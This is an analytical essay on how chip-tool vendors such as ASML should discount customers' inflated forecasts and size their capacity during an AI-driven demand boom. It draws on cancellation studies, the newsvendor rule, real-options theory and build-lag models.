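If a vendor builds tools for 100 soft orders and 53.2% of those orders become firm, it sells 53 tools and has 47 left over. At the study's average price, those 47 would have brought in about $66 million. A vendor that wants to be reasonably confident of selling 100 tools needs about 188 soft orders.

The average hides large differences between types of order. The table below applies the paper's cancellation model to typical values, assuming that the model measures prices in millions of dollars. The "ordinary" order is for a new $1.4 million tool, to be used in a US volume factory with established technology. Each of the other rows differs from it in one way.

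| Type of soft order | Estimated cancellation rate | Tools sold per 100 soft orders |
|---|---|---|
| For a factory that develops new processes | 22% | 78 |
| Older tool, converted for a new process | 39% | 61 |
| Ordinary | 53% | 47 |
| For the new, larger wafers of the time | 66% | 34 |
| For a factory outside the United States | 72% | 28 |

The chipmaker bought most of the tools it forecast for development work but fewer than half of the ordinary ones for mass production. A chipmaker needs only a few tools to develop a process but many to produce chips in volume, so a vendor planning for a surge should probably start by assuming that a customer will buy less than 53% of the tools it forecasts. The percentages are specific to this chipmaker, and the high rate for foreign factories especially may not apply to others.

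A vendor could estimate the same kind of model from its own records. The researchers' model correctly predicted whether the chipmaker would buy or cancel in more than 70% of cases, compared with 53% for always guessing that it would buy.

It is hard to say how far the 53% applies today. The figure describes one unusually powerful customer, which could demand terms that smaller chipmakers would not get. The data also run from the late stages of a boom into the crash of 2001. Many of the cancellations in those last months must have come from a real collapse in demand, so the rate would probably have been higher if the boom had continued. But these forecasts were for particular tools within about two years. Capacity plans often extend further ahead, where forecasts are unlikely to be more reliable.

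As a rough modern comparison, ASML's 2025 sales were slightly less than half of the capacity in its 2022 plan. The similarity to the older 53% figure is partly a coincidence, because the plan included slack, but it suggests that the older figure isn't absurd.

### When the rate should change

The easiest way to adjust a forecast is by the customer's track record. A chipmaker that has bought 80% of what it forecast over several years deserves more trust than one that has bought 40%. Vendors should look at dates as well as quantities, since a customer that takes a tool two years late still leaves the vendor's capacity idle in the meantime. They should also check their own delivery record, because if customers cancel more after late deliveries, fixing the delays may make customers' forecasts more reliable.

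Raw cancellation rates can be misleading when customers place duplicate orders. In Armony and Plambeck's model, customers who can't get a product from one distributor order it from two, then cancel the slower order. A manufacturer that doesn't know about the duplicates overestimates both demand and how readily customers cancel. These errors can lead it to build too little capacity in the short run, though it builds too much in the long run if demand is stable. A vendor should therefore try to find out whether a customer that cancelled a tool order bought from a competitor or bought nothing.

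This is simpler for ASML in EUV, where it has no rivals and can add up every customer's forecasts. The chipmaker in the 2005 study also bought each type of tool from only one vendor, so duplicate orders to rival vendors don't explain its 47% cancellation rate. Vendors that compete for the same sale, as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron often do, may need to discount forecasts more. But when EUV systems are scarce, a chipmaker has a stronger reason to exaggerate its forecast to ASML because it can't buy them elsewhere.

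The stage of the cycle matters too, although the evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues argue that customers play the rationing game only when demand is rising, which suggests forecasts are least reliable in a boom. But in Terwiesch and colleagues' cancellation model, the odds of cancellation were just 2% lower in an upturn than in a downturn. One possible reason is that the chipmaker placed many soft orders in the boom and cancelled them in the crash. Another is that a book-to-bill ratio above one is a poor sign of rationing, because a vendor can receive more orders than it bills for and still deliver on time.

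A better warning sign is a vendor that can't meet the demand it already has. ASML was in that position by October 2026, when Shilov reported that the company expected demand to exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028. Customers' eagerness to order for 2030 might show that they really need the machines, but phantom orders would look the same. Large down payments make the two easier to tell apart, since a chipmaker has much less reason to make one on a tool it doesn't expect to use.

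Several customers may also be counting the same future sales in their forecasts. Suppose AI developers will buy enough memory to justify 100 new tools, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron each expect to win half of that business. Together they forecast 150 tools. Each forecast may be honest, but if all 150 tools are built, at least 50 will go unsold. A vendor can catch this by adding up the chips its customers plan to make and comparing the total with what AI developers are likely to buy.

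The vendor has to work out which forecasts overlap. An AI processor needs both logic chips, perhaps from TSMC, and memory chips, perhaps from SK Hynix, so the tools for making them are complements and the vendor should count both. It should also avoid discounting twice for the same overlap. If a customer has cancelled tools in the past because a competitor won the business, the customer's conversion rate already reflects some of the overlap.

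The average conversion rate is also less useful when customers depend on the same end demand. If customers cancelled independently, a vendor with 100 soft orders and a conversion rate of 53% would almost always sell between 43 and 63 tools. But if all the orders depend on spending by a few AI developers, the vendor might sell 80 tools if the boom continues and 26 if it stops. With equal odds, the average is still 53, but neither outcome is close to it. In an AI boom, estimating separate conversion rates for continued growth and a sudden halt is safer than applying one discount to all orders.

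### Whether long relationships keep forecasts honest

Chip-tool makers and chipmakers deal with each other for decades, which should give chipmakers less reason to exaggerate their forecasts. *Information Sharing in a Long-Term Supply Chain Relationship* (Ren, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) works out when it does. In its model, a customer knows whether its demand is likely to be high or low and sends the vendor a non-binding forecast. If they deal only once, a customer with low demand will claim that it is high, so the vendor ignores the forecast and builds a compromise amount based on its general knowledge of the market. Both could do better if the customer told the truth.

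A vendor that deals repeatedly with a customer can keep a scorecard of whether the customer forecasts high demand suspiciously often and whether its orders match its forecasts. If the customer scores well enough over a long review period, the vendor keeps trusting it. If it scores badly, the vendor ignores its forecasts for a set period, and the customer has to manage with the compromise amount. The review covers many forecasts because an honest customer will sometimes forecast high demand and then have a bad year. Ren and colleagues proved that honest forecasting can be stable under such a system if both sides care enough about the future, the reviews are long enough and the checks are good enough.

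The checks take a long time, though. Suppose high demand normally occurs half the time and the customer sends a forecast every quarter. The customer could forecast high demand six times in two years, instead of the expected four, and still pass a standard 95% statistical test. Over four years, it could do so 11 times in 16. Checking the size of its orders would help catch exaggeration sooner, but a vendor can easily build a factory before it can establish that a customer exaggerates.

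In a doctoral thesis on the same industry, *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain*, Ren (2003) found that honest forecasting is more likely when the industry is stable, when companies value long relationships and when exaggeration is fairly easy to detect. Chipmakers have good reason to value long relationships with toolmakers. A chipmaker that loses ASML's trust can't take its EUV business elsewhere, and it will need more machines for the next generation of chips.

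A takeoff-scale surge would make all three conditions harder to meet. The scorecard works only if the vendor knows how often high demand should occur, and the model assumes that demand in one period doesn't depend on demand in the previous one. In a surge, a customer might forecast record demand every quarter for three years and be right each time. The vendor couldn't tell an honest customer from a dishonest one until the surge ended. The customer might also care less about its reputation if it believed the next two years would decide who dominated the market. The model also has only one customer, so it leaves out the competition for scarce tools that produces phantom orders.

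The chipmaker in the 2005 study began giving vendors ranges, such as "between 5 and 10 tools this year", instead of single numbers that kept changing. Ranges let a customer show its uncertainty, and vendors no longer have to treat every small revision as a broken promise. But they do little to prevent deliberate exaggeration, because a customer can inflate a range as easily as a single number.

Vendors can judge a forecast better by checking it against things that are expensive to fake, such as the customer's cleanroom space, which takes a long time to build. If a chipmaker forecasts 40 tools for 2028 but is building space for only 20, the vendor should plan on selling it about 20.

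## Working out how much capacity is worth its fixed cost

Even after discounting its customers' forecasts, a vendor faces a range of possible demand, perhaps 60 to 140 machines a year. To decide how many it should be able to build, it needs to know roughly how much it would spend on unused halls and staff if it had too much capacity, and how much profit it would lose on missed sales if it had too little.

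### The parts of an expansion

A vendor that wants to build more machines needs assembly halls, test equipment, trained staff, parts, and supplier agreements for more parts. ASML (2025) gives figures for all of these in its annual accounts, but the figures cover the whole company, including offices and research sites, so they overstate what ASML has invested in assembly.

| | End of 2025 | During 2025 | What ASML could recover in a slump |
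|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | €4.8bn | €1.0bn added | Little at first, but buildings last up to 45 years |
| Machinery and equipment | €2.7bn | €0.5bn added | Little, and it loses its value within seven years |
| Manufacturing and supply-chain staff | 11,124 full-time jobs | about €1.7bn in pay and benefits | Future pay, minus severance, but not the training |
| Parts and machines in stock | €12.2bn | €0.5bn charged for obsolete or surplus stock | Most of it, unless designs change |
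| Purchase commitments | €12.7bn | – | Most of it, if ASML cancels in time |

The staff cost is an estimate that multiplies the number of jobs by ASML's average cost per employee, about €153,000.

ASML began work on its second major campus in Eindhoven in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Few other companies would want a cleanroom designed for assembling lithography machines, and ASML owns most of its headquarters buildings, so it can't hand them back to a landlord. But an empty hall is fairly cheap to keep and can be used in the next upturn. Test equipment becomes obsolete faster, because a rig for one model may be useless for the next.

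Temporary workers are the easiest staff to let go in a slump, but ASML has few of them left. It had 2,107 at the end of 2023 and 689 two years later, out of a workforce of about 44,000.

ASML has far more money tied up in inventory than in buildings and equipment. Even in 2025, a good year, it recorded a €469 million charge for inventory it might not be able to use, mainly because of new technology and design changes. It can limit the loss by using some surplus parts in machines it services. Cancelled orders can be worse for a vendor that tailors its tools. Applied Materials, which configures its products to each customer's specifications, warns that changed or cancelled orders can leave it with significant costs it can't recover.

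Most of ASML's purchase agreements let it delay or cancel deliveries up to a set date, so the €9.6 billion of commitments due within a year are less risky than they look. These terms protect ASML at its suppliers' expense, as they did in 2025.

Zeiss, which makes ASML's lenses and mirrors, gets more support. At the end of 2025, ASML had paid it about €1.2 billion in advance. longform.social reports that ASML had also lent Zeiss €1.9 billion, including new loans that year to finance its capital spending. ASML can't cancel this support because it has already handed over the money, but it should get most of the money back as lenses or repayments.

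### How fixed costs magnify booms and slumps

Suppose a vendor sells tools for €10 million each. The parts for each tool cost €4 million, and staff, buildings and research cost €350 million a year however many tools it sells. It can build 120 tools a year, or 160 if it spends another €60 million a year.

| € million | 60 tools wanted | 100 tools wanted | 160 tools wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales without the expansion | 600 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
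| Parts | −240 | −400 | −480 |
| Fixed costs | −350 | −350 | −350 |
| Profit without the expansion | 10 | 250 | 370 |
| Profit with the expansion | −50 | 190 | 550 |

When demand falls from 100 tools to 60, sales fall by 40% but profit falls by 96%. This effect is called operating leverage, and it gets stronger as fixed costs rise. It also makes profit rise faster than sales when sales grow. ASML's sales rose 15.6% in 2025, and its operating profit rose 25.3%. In the third quarter of 2026, its sales were 25% higher than in the previous quarter. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that its net income rose 70%, from €2.92 billion to €4.96 billion. Fixed costs don't explain all of this, since ASML's profits also depend on its prices and on which machines it sells.

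In the example, the expansion costs the vendor €60 million in a bad or ordinary year and earns it an extra €180 million in a boom. The expansion is worthwhile if the chance of a boom is above 25%.

Accounting rules may make managers warier of expanding than this calculation suggests. ASML normally includes factory overheads in the value of the machines it is building, so those overheads don't reduce profit until the machines are sold. When production falls below its normal level, ASML has to count some of the overheads as a cost straight away. Idle capacity therefore reduces gross margin almost immediately, while the accounts never show the profit lost on a missed sale.

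### The newsvendor rule

Economists call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to decide how many copies to buy before knowing how many people will want one. Let co be the cost of an idle unit of capacity and cu the loss from a missing one. An extra unit gains the vendor cu if demand exceeds capacity and costs it co if not. If P is the chance that demand exceeds capacity, the vendor should keep adding units as long as P × cu is greater than (1 − P) × co. It should stop when:

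P = co / (cu + co)

In the example above, the expansion costs €60 million for 40 tools, so co is €1.5 million. When a customer wants a tool that the vendor lacks the capacity to build, the vendor loses the €10 million price but saves €4 million on parts and €1.5 million on capacity, so cu is €4.5 million. P is 1.5 / 6, or 25%, as before.

If cu and co are equal, the vendor should build for median demand, which is 100 machines if every number from 60 to 140 is equally likely. If cu is a fifth of co, the vendor should build for about the 17th percentile, or 73 machines. Demand would then exceed capacity five times out of six, but this would still be the most profitable choice on average.

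The rule applies to the vendor's own estimate of demand. If the vendor used its customers' inflated forecasts instead, even the 17th percentile might be too high. The rule also ignores risk, so a company that could go bankrupt in a bad year should build less. That matters much more for small suppliers than for ASML, which could survive a repeat of 2001.

People don't follow the rule very well. In experiments, they tend to choose a quantity too close to average demand and to adjust it towards the last period's demand. When margins are high, both habits lead to too little capacity at the start of a boom.

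### Why restraint is puzzling for a $200 million machine

ASML's EUV system sales were €11.6 billion in 2025, according to Li (2026), or about €240 million for each of the 48 systems it sold. Four of these were High-NA machines, which are more expensive, so €200 million is a cautious price for a standard one. At ASML's gross margin of about 53.5% across all its systems, a lost sale costs it about €107 million in gross profit, plus the profit on years of servicing and upgrades.

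The cost of an idle slot, meaning the capacity to build one EUV system a year, is harder to estimate. The figures below are rough and mostly err on the high side.

| Cost of leaving one EUV slot idle for a year | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Halls and equipment | €14m |
| Staff | €14m |
| Holding a set of parts | €14m |
| Total | €42m |

The estimate for halls and equipment comes from ASML's 2022 expansion plan, which was to cost about €2.5 billion and add capacity for roughly 20 standard EUV systems, 20 High-NA systems and 225 DUV machines a year. Even if the whole cost is assigned to the 40 EUV systems, it comes to about €63 million a slot, meaning the capacity to build one EUV system a year. Each year, depreciation on a slot would be about €5 million, and the capital would cost another €9 million at 14.2%, the pre-tax discount rate ASML uses to value its main business.

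ASML's manufacturing and supply-chain staff cost about 7% of its system sales, or €14 million for a €200 million machine. The parts for one machine probably cost around €75 million. Holding them for a year would cost about €11 million in capital, plus €3 million for obsolescence at the 2025 rate.

With cu at €107 million and co at €42 million, P is 28%. ASML should therefore build enough capacity to meet demand in 72% of cases, which is about 118 machines if demand is equally likely to be any number from 60 to 140. The gross profit on one extra machine would more than cover the halls and equipment for a slot, even if ASML never used the slot again.

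ASML should limit capacity to median demand only if an idle slot would cost at least €107 million a year, two and a half times the estimate. The cost would come close to that, at €103 million, only if ASML had to throw away all the parts. Building for the 17th percentile of demand would make sense only if an idle slot cost at least €535 million a year, far more than the price of the machine.

Including Zeiss's costs makes little difference. The long-term assets of its chip-optics business grew from €1.9 billion to €3.1 billion in a year, according to ASML's accounts. If ASML had to bear the full cost of these assets, spread over only the 48 EUV systems it sold in 2025, and they lasted ten years, an idle slot would cost about €16 million more a year, but ASML should still build for the 65th percentile.

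Smaller suppliers may have a better reason for restraint. Suppose a supplier makes €100,000 on each part it sells and loses €200,000 on each one it has the capacity to make but can't sell. It should build only enough capacity to meet the 33rd percentile of forecast demand. If ASML has no other source for the part, the supplier's caution limits ASML's output too. This reasoning doesn't seem to explain restraint at Zeiss, whose chip-optics business made a net profit of 26% of sales, not far below ASML's 29%.

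For ASML itself, the other possibility is that a missed sale costs less than €107 million. If an idle slot costs €42 million, building for less than median demand is justified only if a missed sale costs less than €42 million. Building for the 17th percentile of demand is justified only if a missed sale costs about €8 million.

### Customers who wait

ASML has no rivals in EUV, so a chipmaker that can't get a machine may just wait. If the chipmaker takes delivery a year late, ASML still makes its €107 million, and at a discount rate of 14.2% the delay costs ASML only €13 million.

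| When ASML makes the missed sale | Loss from the missed sale (cu) | Demand percentile to build for |
|---|---|---|
| Never | €107m | 72nd |
| Five years late | €52m | 55th |
| Three years late | €35m | 45th |
| One year late | €13m | 24th |

Customers' willingness to wait could therefore explain a great deal of ASML's reluctance to expand, even if ASML isn't especially afraid of a crash and doesn't want a shortage.

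But ASML recovers the missed sale only when it has a slot that would otherwise be empty. If it is fully booked next year too, the late machine delays another customer's order, which delays someone else's, and so on until demand weakens. ASML therefore doesn't recover the sale until the shortage ends, which may take much longer than any one customer waits.

By this measure, the one-year row looks too optimistic for ASML today. Li reports that €25.5 billion of ASML's backlog at the end of 2025 was for EUV systems, which is more than two years of EUV sales at that year's rate. The shortage ASML expects in 2027 and 2028 would last at least two years. ASML should build for a little less than median demand if the shortage lasts three years, and for a little more if it lasts five.

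Some customers won't come back. The boom might end while they wait, or they might learn to make do with fewer machines. ASML can still profit from a customer that upgrades its existing machines instead of buying new ones. Nordqvist reports that servicing and upgrades brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

A delay can cost the chipmaker far more than it costs ASML. An old industry estimate puts the loss from a held-up factory at more than $100,000 an hour, or about $17 million a week. That is more than ASML would lose by delivering an EUV system a year late. A chipmaker facing such a delay should be willing to pay a lot for extra capacity that ASML has little reason to build on its own.

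### What a sole supplier gains by holding back

Extra capacity can also reduce the price a vendor gets for all its machines. Suppose a sole supplier sells 60 EUV systems a year at €200 million each. Each costs €93 million to make, so its gross profit is €6.42 billion. To sell 70, it has to lower the price to €190 million. Its gross profit rises to €6.79 billion, so the ten extra machines add €37 million each. If it had to lower the price to €184 million, it would make less money from 70 machines than from 60.

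A vendor with rivals bears only part of the cost of lower prices. Suppose three equal vendors sell 20 machines each, and one of them adds ten. The price still falls to €190 million, but its rivals make two-thirds of the existing sales. The vendor that expands gains €770 million, while the other two lose €400 million between them.

The toolmaker has even more reason to expand if a rival would otherwise add the ten machines. The price will then fall whether or not it expands, so it compares selling 30 machines at the lower price with selling 20 at that same price.

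| Vendor adding ten machines | Gain per extra machine | Demand percentile to build for |
|---|---|---|
| Sole supplier | €37m | 47th |
| One of three vendors | €77m | 65th |
| One of three, when a rival would otherwise expand | €97m | 70th |

The percentiles hold if an idle slot costs €42 million and customers don't wait. If customers do wait, the sole supplier has even less reason to expand.

The prices in this example are invented, and the argument depends on how much prices respond to supply. ASML negotiates with a handful of large customers that it will need for decades, so it may ration its machines in a shortage rather than charge as much as it can. If scarcity doesn't raise its prices, extra capacity won't lower them much, and the argument from market power is weaker, though the argument from patient customers would still hold.

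A sole supplier can benefit from a long queue even if its prices never change. The queue protects it in a slump and gives customers a reason to order early and pay deposits. More capacity would shorten the queue. ASML is looking at ways to build more than 110 EUV systems in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*, which cites JPMorgan analysts who met ASML's chief financial officer. At that rate and the 2025 average price, ASML would work through its end-2025 EUV backlog in less than a year.

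Lithography machines also last a long time, so some of the machines ASML sells in a boom may replace sales it would have made a few years later. In that case, the extra capacity has mostly brought its profits forward.

A sole supplier can therefore end up with too little capacity for its customers without trying to create a shortage, simply because its executives estimate honestly how much an extra machine would add to profits. But they could easily underestimate the long-term cost of keeping customers waiting, including the risk Fouquet raised that customers will turn to other technologies.

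### Vendors that can lose the sale

Most other vendors have less freedom to make customers wait. Lam Research leads the market for etching tools but is second in deposition, according to Morningstar's *Lam Research Corp*. A chipmaker that can't get a deposition tool from Lam may be able to buy one elsewhere. Applied Materials, which competes with Lam in both markets, tells shareholders it sees significant opportunities to gain share.

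One missed sale can lead to others. For each step of a manufacturing process, a chipmaker chooses a particular tool, called the tool of record. It will usually buy more of the same tool as it expands, because switching means testing and adjusting the process again. Applied lists the difficulty of becoming the tool of record among its risks. If a vendor loses two later orders along with the one it couldn't fill, cu, the profit lost by being one unit short, is about three times as large. If an idle unit costs as much as the profit on a single sale, the vendor should then build enough capacity to meet the 75th percentile of demand, up from the median.

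The same reluctance to switch can protect a vendor for a while. A chipmaker already using Lam's tool in a process may put up with a long wait, then choose Applied's for its next generation of chips. Lam's sales might not suffer until years after the late delivery, when the cause would be hard to identify. A vendor that looks only at this year's cancelled orders could therefore overestimate its customers' patience.

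A vendor with rivals should therefore aim for a higher percentile of demand than a sole supplier. But it may have to discount its customers' forecasts more heavily, so it may not build much more than a sole supplier with the same forecasts would.

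## Deciding whether to build now or wait for firm orders

The calculations above assume that a vendor has to decide today, but it can also wait a few months to see which soft orders its customers confirm. It can then build with less risk of being wrong, but its new capacity arrives later. The vendor's decision lag is the time between the first sign of higher demand and its commitment to expand, and its build lag is the time from that commitment to the first extra tools. Vendors face a small version of this choice whenever a customer forecasts a single tool, and there is direct evidence of how one vendor made it.

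### When to start a single tool

*Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) followed 143 soft orders that a major chipmaker placed with one large vendor, over 18 months from January 1999. The chipmaker cancelled 43, changed the delivery date of another 76, and kept the original date for only 24.

The vendor took about four and a half months to build a tool, but chipmakers wanted delivery within three. If it waited for a firm order, it would usually be late. If it started on a soft order, it might finish too early or spend months on a tool before the chipmaker cancelled the order.

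The vendor's accounts don't record the cost of annoying a customer, so the researchers inferred how it weighed these risks from its behaviour. Their model has a cost for each month that a tool is late (g), a cost for each month of work on an order that is later cancelled (c), and a cost for each month that a finished tool waits for its delivery date (h). Any set of costs implies a best day to start work, and the researchers looked for the costs whose best start days fitted the dates on which the vendor actually finished its tools. This method gives only the ratios between costs, so they set the cost of a month's delay to 1. On that scale, a month of work on a cancelled order cost about 2.1, and holding a finished tool for a month cost about 3.0.

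So the vendor behaved as if finishing a month early were three times as bad as finishing a month late, even though a late tool can hold up a whole chip factory. One likely reason is that the chipmaker bought each type of tool from only one vendor. A vendor that delivered late might lose future business, but it was in no immediate danger of losing the order.

Suppose the chipmaker never cancelled. Starting a day later would then save the vendor h if the tool was going to be early and cost it g if the tool was going to be late. The best start date balances the two:

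P(late) × g = (1 − P(late)) × h

P(late) = h / (g + h) = 3.03 / 4.03 ≈ 75%

This is the newsvendor rule applied to time instead of quantity. A vendor with these costs would start so late that it missed three out of four delivery dates, even if every order were certain. The risk of cancellation makes it start even later. With a 30% cancellation rate and the paper's estimate of how quickly orders become final, a vendor whose best start date is three months after the first forecast would miss about 87% of its dates. Most of the misses would be short, though. In the model, the average delay is about 11 days.

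Cohen and colleagues then used the model to estimate how the vendor would respond if its costs changed.

| Change | Reduction in the average delay |
|---|---|
| Double the vendor's cost of being late | 0.15 months |
| Halve its cost of holding finished tools | 0.10 months |
| Halve its cost of cancellations | 0.03 months |
| Halve its holding and cancellation costs together | 0.15 months |

A chipmaker could double the vendor's cost of delivering late by charging a fee, or reduce the vendor's holding cost by accepting and paying for tools early. Neither change would eliminate the delay. By the formula above, a vendor facing double the late cost would still miss 60% of its delivery dates even if no orders were cancelled, and the late cost would have to triple for it to deliver on time half the time. Halving the holding and cancellation costs together helps slightly more than the sum of halving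 each alone, because either cost is enough to make the vendor hesitate.

The method assumes that the vendor knows the odds and chooses the cheapest start date. If the vendor started late out of habit, or because it was short of parts, the researchers could mistake this for a fear of finishing early. They allowed for congestion at the vendor, and its managers told them that this chipmaker's orders always had priority. But the vendor had no record of when it started each tool, so the researchers estimated build times and start dates from the finishing dates.

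The model explains 40% of the variation in those dates. The holding cost's reported standard error of 0.013 is also hard to believe, because it is tiny for a sample of 100 tools and doesn't match the p-value of 0.002 beside it. The finding that this vendor would rather be late than early is more credible than the exact ratios.

### When to build a factory

A vendor that starts a tool too early risks a few months of work and some parts, but one that builds a factory too early can be stuck with it for decades. Boeing's suppliers faced this problem in 1997, when the company was pushing for record production. According to Cohen and colleagues, many suppliers apparently distrusted Boeing's forecast and didn't expand enough to fill its orders, which left Boeing short of parts. A year later the Asian financial crisis had reduced demand for aircraft, and the suppliers' caution looked wise.

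Economists call the ability to postpone an investment a real option, because it resembles a financial option to buy a share later at a fixed price. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives an example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, the factory's output is worth $1,100, so building now gains $300.

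If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected gain in today's money is $386. It misses a year of sales, but it avoids paying $800 for a factory that might be worth $550. Building now is better only if the factory costs less than $642 or, at the original cost of $800, the chance of a price rise is above 88%. At $642, the factory is worth about 1.7 times its cost.

The widget firm has to wait only a year to learn everything. In practice, news about demand keeps arriving. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out the basic rule for this case in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later made it standard. It says that a firm should invest only when the value of the finished project, V, is high enough compared with its cost, I:

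V ≥ I × β / (β − 1)

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{ [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² }

Here r is the discount rate and σ is the volatility of the project's value, roughly the size of a typical yearly change. The payout rate, δ, is the return investors require from such a project minus the rate at which they expect its value to grow. It measures what the firm gives up each year by not having the factory.

With r and δ both at 4% and volatility at 20%, β is ½ + √(¼ + 2), or 2, so the project has to be worth twice its cost to justify building now. At 40% volatility, β falls to about 1.37 and the project has to be worth about 3.7 times its cost. Under an ordinary profitability test, the project would only have to be worth more than its cost.

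Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, explain the rule as a choice between a larger gain and an earlier one. A firm that waits for a higher value makes more when it builds, but it has to wait longer on average and may never build at all. If the project is worth V₀ today and the firm waits until it is worth V, the expected gain in today's money is:

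(V₀ / V)^β × (V − I)

The V that maximizes this is I × β / (β − 1). Suppose a factory costs €100 million and is now worth €150 million. Building now gains €50 million. If β is 2, waiting until the factory is worth €200 million gains (150/200)² × €100 million, or about €56 million. Under the rule, the vendor should wait, but it would gain only about €6 million less by building now. The threshold can therefore make waiting seem more valuable than it is.

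The threshold also depends heavily on the payout rate. The table uses a discount rate of 4%.

| Payout rate | Required value ÷ cost at 20% volatility | At 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 4% | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 8% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

A payout rate of 20% might fit a boom that the vendor expects to fade. Most of the profit from new capacity would then come in the first few years, so a vendor that waited for certainty would miss much of it.

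Studies of actual investment find that uncertainty reduces it, though perhaps by less than the larger thresholds suggest. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found that US manufacturers invested less when they faced more uncertainty, as the theory predicts. Pindyck and Solimano, in *Economic Instability and Aggregate Investment*, compared countries and found the predicted effect, but only a moderate one.

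### Does the option to wait explain ASML's caution?

The rough figures in the previous section can be used to test this. On those figures, a slot for building one more EUV system a year would need about €63 million of halls and equipment, plus about €33 million a year for staff, parts and depreciation. The extra gross profit depends on when ASML would otherwise have made the sale. If the slot's yearly gain stays flat, the payout rate (that gain as a share of the slot's value) equals the return ASML requires, 14.2%. With an interest rate of 4%, the slot then has to be worth 1.2 times its cost to justify building now if volatility is 20%, and 1.7 times if it is 40%.

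| When ASML would otherwise make the sale | Yearly gain from the slot | Value of the slot ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never | €74m | 8.3 |
| Five years late | €19m | 2.1 |
| Three years late | €2m | 0.2 |
| One year late | −€20m | Below zero |

ASML should build in the top two cases and not in the bottom two, and an ordinary profitability test gives the same answers. The option to wait would change the answer in the second case only if volatility were above about 50%, which is possible given a vendor's high fixed costs.

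These figures generously assume that customers need the slot every year. If they needed it only half the time, ASML should build only if it would otherwise lose the missed sales for good, in which case the slot would be worth about 2.3 times its cost. Uncertainty about demand still matters because it affects how often ASML would use the slot. But the extra caution that comes from being able to wait seems to matter much less than whether customers ASML couldn't supply would come back later.

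### Fast growth

Fast growth has opposing effects on the decision to build. It makes a factory worth more today, but in the basic model it also raises the ratio of value to cost required before building, because a firm that waits keeps the chance to build something more valuable later.

Suppose the discount and payout rates are both 4% and volatility is 20%. The vendor should build once the expansion would be worth twice its cost, which means earning 8% of that cost a year. If expected growth is two percentage points higher, the payout rate falls to 2% and the expansion must be worth 3.4 times its cost. But that requires a yearly profit of only 6.8% of the cost, so the vendor would build slightly sooner.

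The formula does not work if the vendor expects the project's value to grow forever at a rate above its required return. Pindyck points out that the firm would then never invest, because it would always gain more by keeping the option to invest later. No surge in AI demand could last forever, so this limit of the formula is not a reason for vendors to avoid expanding during a boom.

Growth makes waiting much more expensive when factories take time to build. Suppose a vendor can build 100 tools a year, exactly what customers want today, and an expansion takes two years. If the vendor waits a year before committing, the extra capacity will arrive in three years instead of two.

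| Yearly growth in demand | Tools wanted in that year | Tools the vendor can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 121 | 21 |
| 30% | 169 | 69 |
| 100% | 400 | 300 |

In a takeoff-scale surge, a vendor that delays expansion by a year could lose sales equal to three times its current annual output. It will recover some of these sales if customers wait, but not if the surge ends first.

Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, also find that longer lags and greater uncertainty normally make a firm hold out for better prospects before it invests. They can have the opposite effect if growth is fast enough or the firm can recover enough of its money, but recovering money is harder for ASML because its halls are specialised.

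### Build lags

A two-year build lag is fairly typical across industries. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) cites data on listed companies in which installing a facility took about two years on average, with no significant difference between booms and slumps. Chip-tool makers face their own bottlenecks, but few could expand instantly once orders were firm.

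In 1996 Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed that uncertainty, which usually leads firms to delay investment, can lead them to invest sooner when projects take a long time to build. In the basic model, waiting is attractive because a firm can respond at once to good news. When building takes a long time, a firm that waits may miss the best years. If a firm can also abandon a project that turns out badly, a wider range of outcomes increases its possible gains more than its possible losses.

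In a modified version of this model, *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* found that uncertainty discourages investment when the lag is short. When the lag is long enough, a moderate increase in uncertainty encourages investment, but a larger one discourages it.

*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) quantifies how volatile demand affects when an electric utility builds, using a utility whose demand grows by 350 megawatts a year. When plants took one year to build, raising the volatility of demand from 10 to 450 megawatts made the utility start its next plant about a year later. When they took eight years, the same increase made it start slightly earlier. Excess capacity is the main risk for a utility that can build quickly, but slow construction adds the risk of shortages.

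In a version of the model with no discounting, where a missing unit of capacity costs the utility 2.5 times as much as an idle one, uncertainty has no effect on the utility's plans once the build lag exceeds about ten months. If a missing unit costs only a tenth as much as an idle one, the lag has to exceed 7.2 years for this to happen. ASML, as a sole supplier with patient customers, is closer to the second case, so a long lag may do little to make it build early unless it suffers from the shortage itself.

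The reversal also seems to be small where it occurs. Aid, Federico and colleagues (2014), in *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty*, note that in one earlier simulation, a fivefold increase in uncertainty moved the investment threshold by only 1%. Lags are therefore a better argument for giving volatility less weight than for treating it as a reason to build.

Aid and colleagues give a more practical rule, derived for electricity. A firm's committed capacity is what it already has plus what it is building. This total shouldn't fall below the demand the firm expects when a plant started today would open, minus one allowance for paying in advance and another for risk. Their model describes what is best for society, or what firms would do in a competitive market, so a sole supplier may well choose less capacity.

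Suppose a vendor can build 100 tools a year and is adding capacity for 40 more. Demand is 100 tools a year, and new capacity takes two years to build. If demand grows by 30% a year, the vendor should expect to need capacity for 169 tools, so it should commit to about 29 more, before applying the two allowances. If demand grows by 20% a year, it should expect to need 144 and commit to only 4 more. The researchers found that, for investments with long lags, misjudging the growth trend does much more harm than misjudging volatility.

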